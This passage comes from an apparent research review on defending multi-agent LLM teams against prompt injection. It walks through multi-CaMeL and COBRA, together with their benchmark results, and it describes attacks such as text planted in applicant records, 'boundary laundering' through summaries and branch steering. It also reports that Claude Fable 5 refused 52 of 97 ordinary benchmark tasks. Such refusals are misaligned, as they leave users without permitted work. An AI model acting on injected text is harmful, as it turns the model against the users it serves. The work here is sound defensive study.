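- (ii) For any agent, any two of its tools (which may be the same tool twice) and any input q, some instruction makes the agent call the first tool with q and then call the second with an input that depends on the result.

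Let Aᵢ be an agent with an untrusted tool T. Since the team has at least two agents, Aᵢ has a child or a parent.

**Case 1: Aᵢ has a child, Aⱼ.** By (ii), some instruction makes Aᵢ call T and then give Aⱼ an instruction that depends on T's output. Aⱼ treats that instruction as trusted, so its plan depends on untrusted data. For example, a lead agent might read a web page and then write a sub-agent's task based on it.

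**Case 2: Aᵢ has a parent, Aⱼ.** By (i), some instruction q makes Aᵢ call T and return the output. By (ii), some instruction makes Aⱼ call Aᵢ with q, then call it again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. Aᵢ's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

In the applicant team, the database agent has a parent but no child, so Case 2 applies. The orchestrator could ask it for the records and then send it a second request based on what they contain. In the actual attack, the second request went to the messaging agent instead, which (ii) also allows. In the proof, the second instruction goes back to the same agent because a team of two has no third agent.

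The assumption is mild for general-purpose agents, since "look this up, then act on what you find" is an ordinary request. But the result shows only that some instruction breaks the guarantee, not how often people give such instructions or how often the receiving model would act on planted text. Even a harmless change to the plan in response to a record would count as a violation.

A developer could avoid the result by making the assumption false, for example by letting the orchestrator send only fixed sentences. On its own, this restriction would also stop the orchestrator from passing on a summary.

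### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, passes the summary separately from the instruction. A call from one agent to another contains a message with the instruction and a set of variables with any data that came from tools. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message, but the program it writes can fetch the variables when it runs.

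For Julie's summary, the messaging agent would receive a message containing a request to send the attached text to Julie on Slack, with the summary passed as a variable. Its planning model would write a program with one Slack call and no email. The planted instruction could still appear in the text of the Slack message, where Julie's assistant might read it, but it couldn't change the team's plan.

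The interpreter enforces the separation by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output, so the design doesn't rely on the orchestrator using the right channel. It also keeps the record of where each value came from as the value moves between agents, so a policy on applicants' data can still apply when the messaging agent tries to send the summary.

### What the protection achieves and costs

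To measure the effect on attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. They divided the tools among two to four specialists under an orchestrator, and tested each model on 949 attacked instances in each setting. They also used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers industrial equipment management, to measure task success without attacks. Each group of three figures in the table gives results without CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

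| Model | Successful attacks, MultiAgentDojo (%) | Completed tasks, AssetOpsBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 |
| Average | 12.9 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 57.9 / 54.7 |

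Most of the gain in security came from putting CaMeL on each agent. About nine of the 4,745 attacks (0.2%) still succeeded, all through boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness could write text designed to survive a summary and reach the next agent, which would probably work more often.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any form of CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance. When GPT-Red was free to adapt, it could break models up to and including GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise caution that the 0% attack success rate may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. The test therefore can't show whether multi-CaMeL would make GPT-5.5 safer in practice.

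On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For GPT-4.1, the further drop was 16 points, which is probably too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 lost only eight points in total on AssetOpsBench, but its success rate on MultiAgentDojo's ordinary tasks fell from 86.6% to 66.0%.

Most of the failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its program already contains. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the parent's program continued as if it had received the right data. In the applicant team, Julie could get a summary of last year's applicants this way.

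Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers suspect that features of a security test triggered the refusals. Fable 5 still completed 69% of all the tasks without CaMeL, so it presumably refused some of the 52 in only some settings. On the other 45 tasks, success fell from 91.1% without CaMeL to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

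These results can't be ranked against the 4.2% that Paul and Nandy report for their six-agent team, because the attacks, models and definitions of success all differ. The more important difference is that a new wording may get past a filter that learned from earlier attacks, but no wording can by itself move a tool's output into multi-CaMeL's instruction channel, provided the interpreter correctly tracks where each value came from.

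### Attacks that stay within the plan

The current interpreter makes some mistakes of that kind. Suppose a program sets a value to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" if a record contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is absent, the interpreter may still treat "routine" as trusted, even though an applicant's text determined the value. The value could then become part of an instruction to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL.

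Their guarantee also covers only teams arranged as a tree. A group chat has no single parent whose messages count as the user's, and agents with a shared memory can influence each other without calling one another. The researchers suggest applying the same principle to such teams, that text should never become more trusted when it passes from one agent to another, but have not yet worked out how to enforce it.

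Even a perfect interpreter would allow branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which planned branch a run takes. If the program normally sends the summary to Julie, but sends it to the head of recruitment when a record is marked confidential, an applicant could choose the recipient by writing "confidential" in a free-text field.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because their plans must allow for many situations. Foerster and colleagues found that these plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dealing with such notices.

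Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that attacks succeeded against a CaMeL-based agent in 87.8% of 74 test cases, nearly as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their defence, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the run, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Software then checks every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. No attack succeeded against COBRA on the full benchmark, and it kept 97% of the success on ordinary tasks.

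The same researchers designed the benchmark and the defence, so the 0% result still needs to be confirmed in tests with attackers who adapt to COBRA. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on four benchmarks designed by other researchers, but those benchmarks test computer-use agents or the MCP tool interface, not teams of agents that hand work to each other.

COBRA limits what each branch can do, but it doesn't verify that the condition for taking a branch is true. In the applicant team, similar limits could stop the summary from going to a stranger. But if the manager had approved both Julie and the head of recruitment as recipients, a false line in a record could still determine which of them received it.
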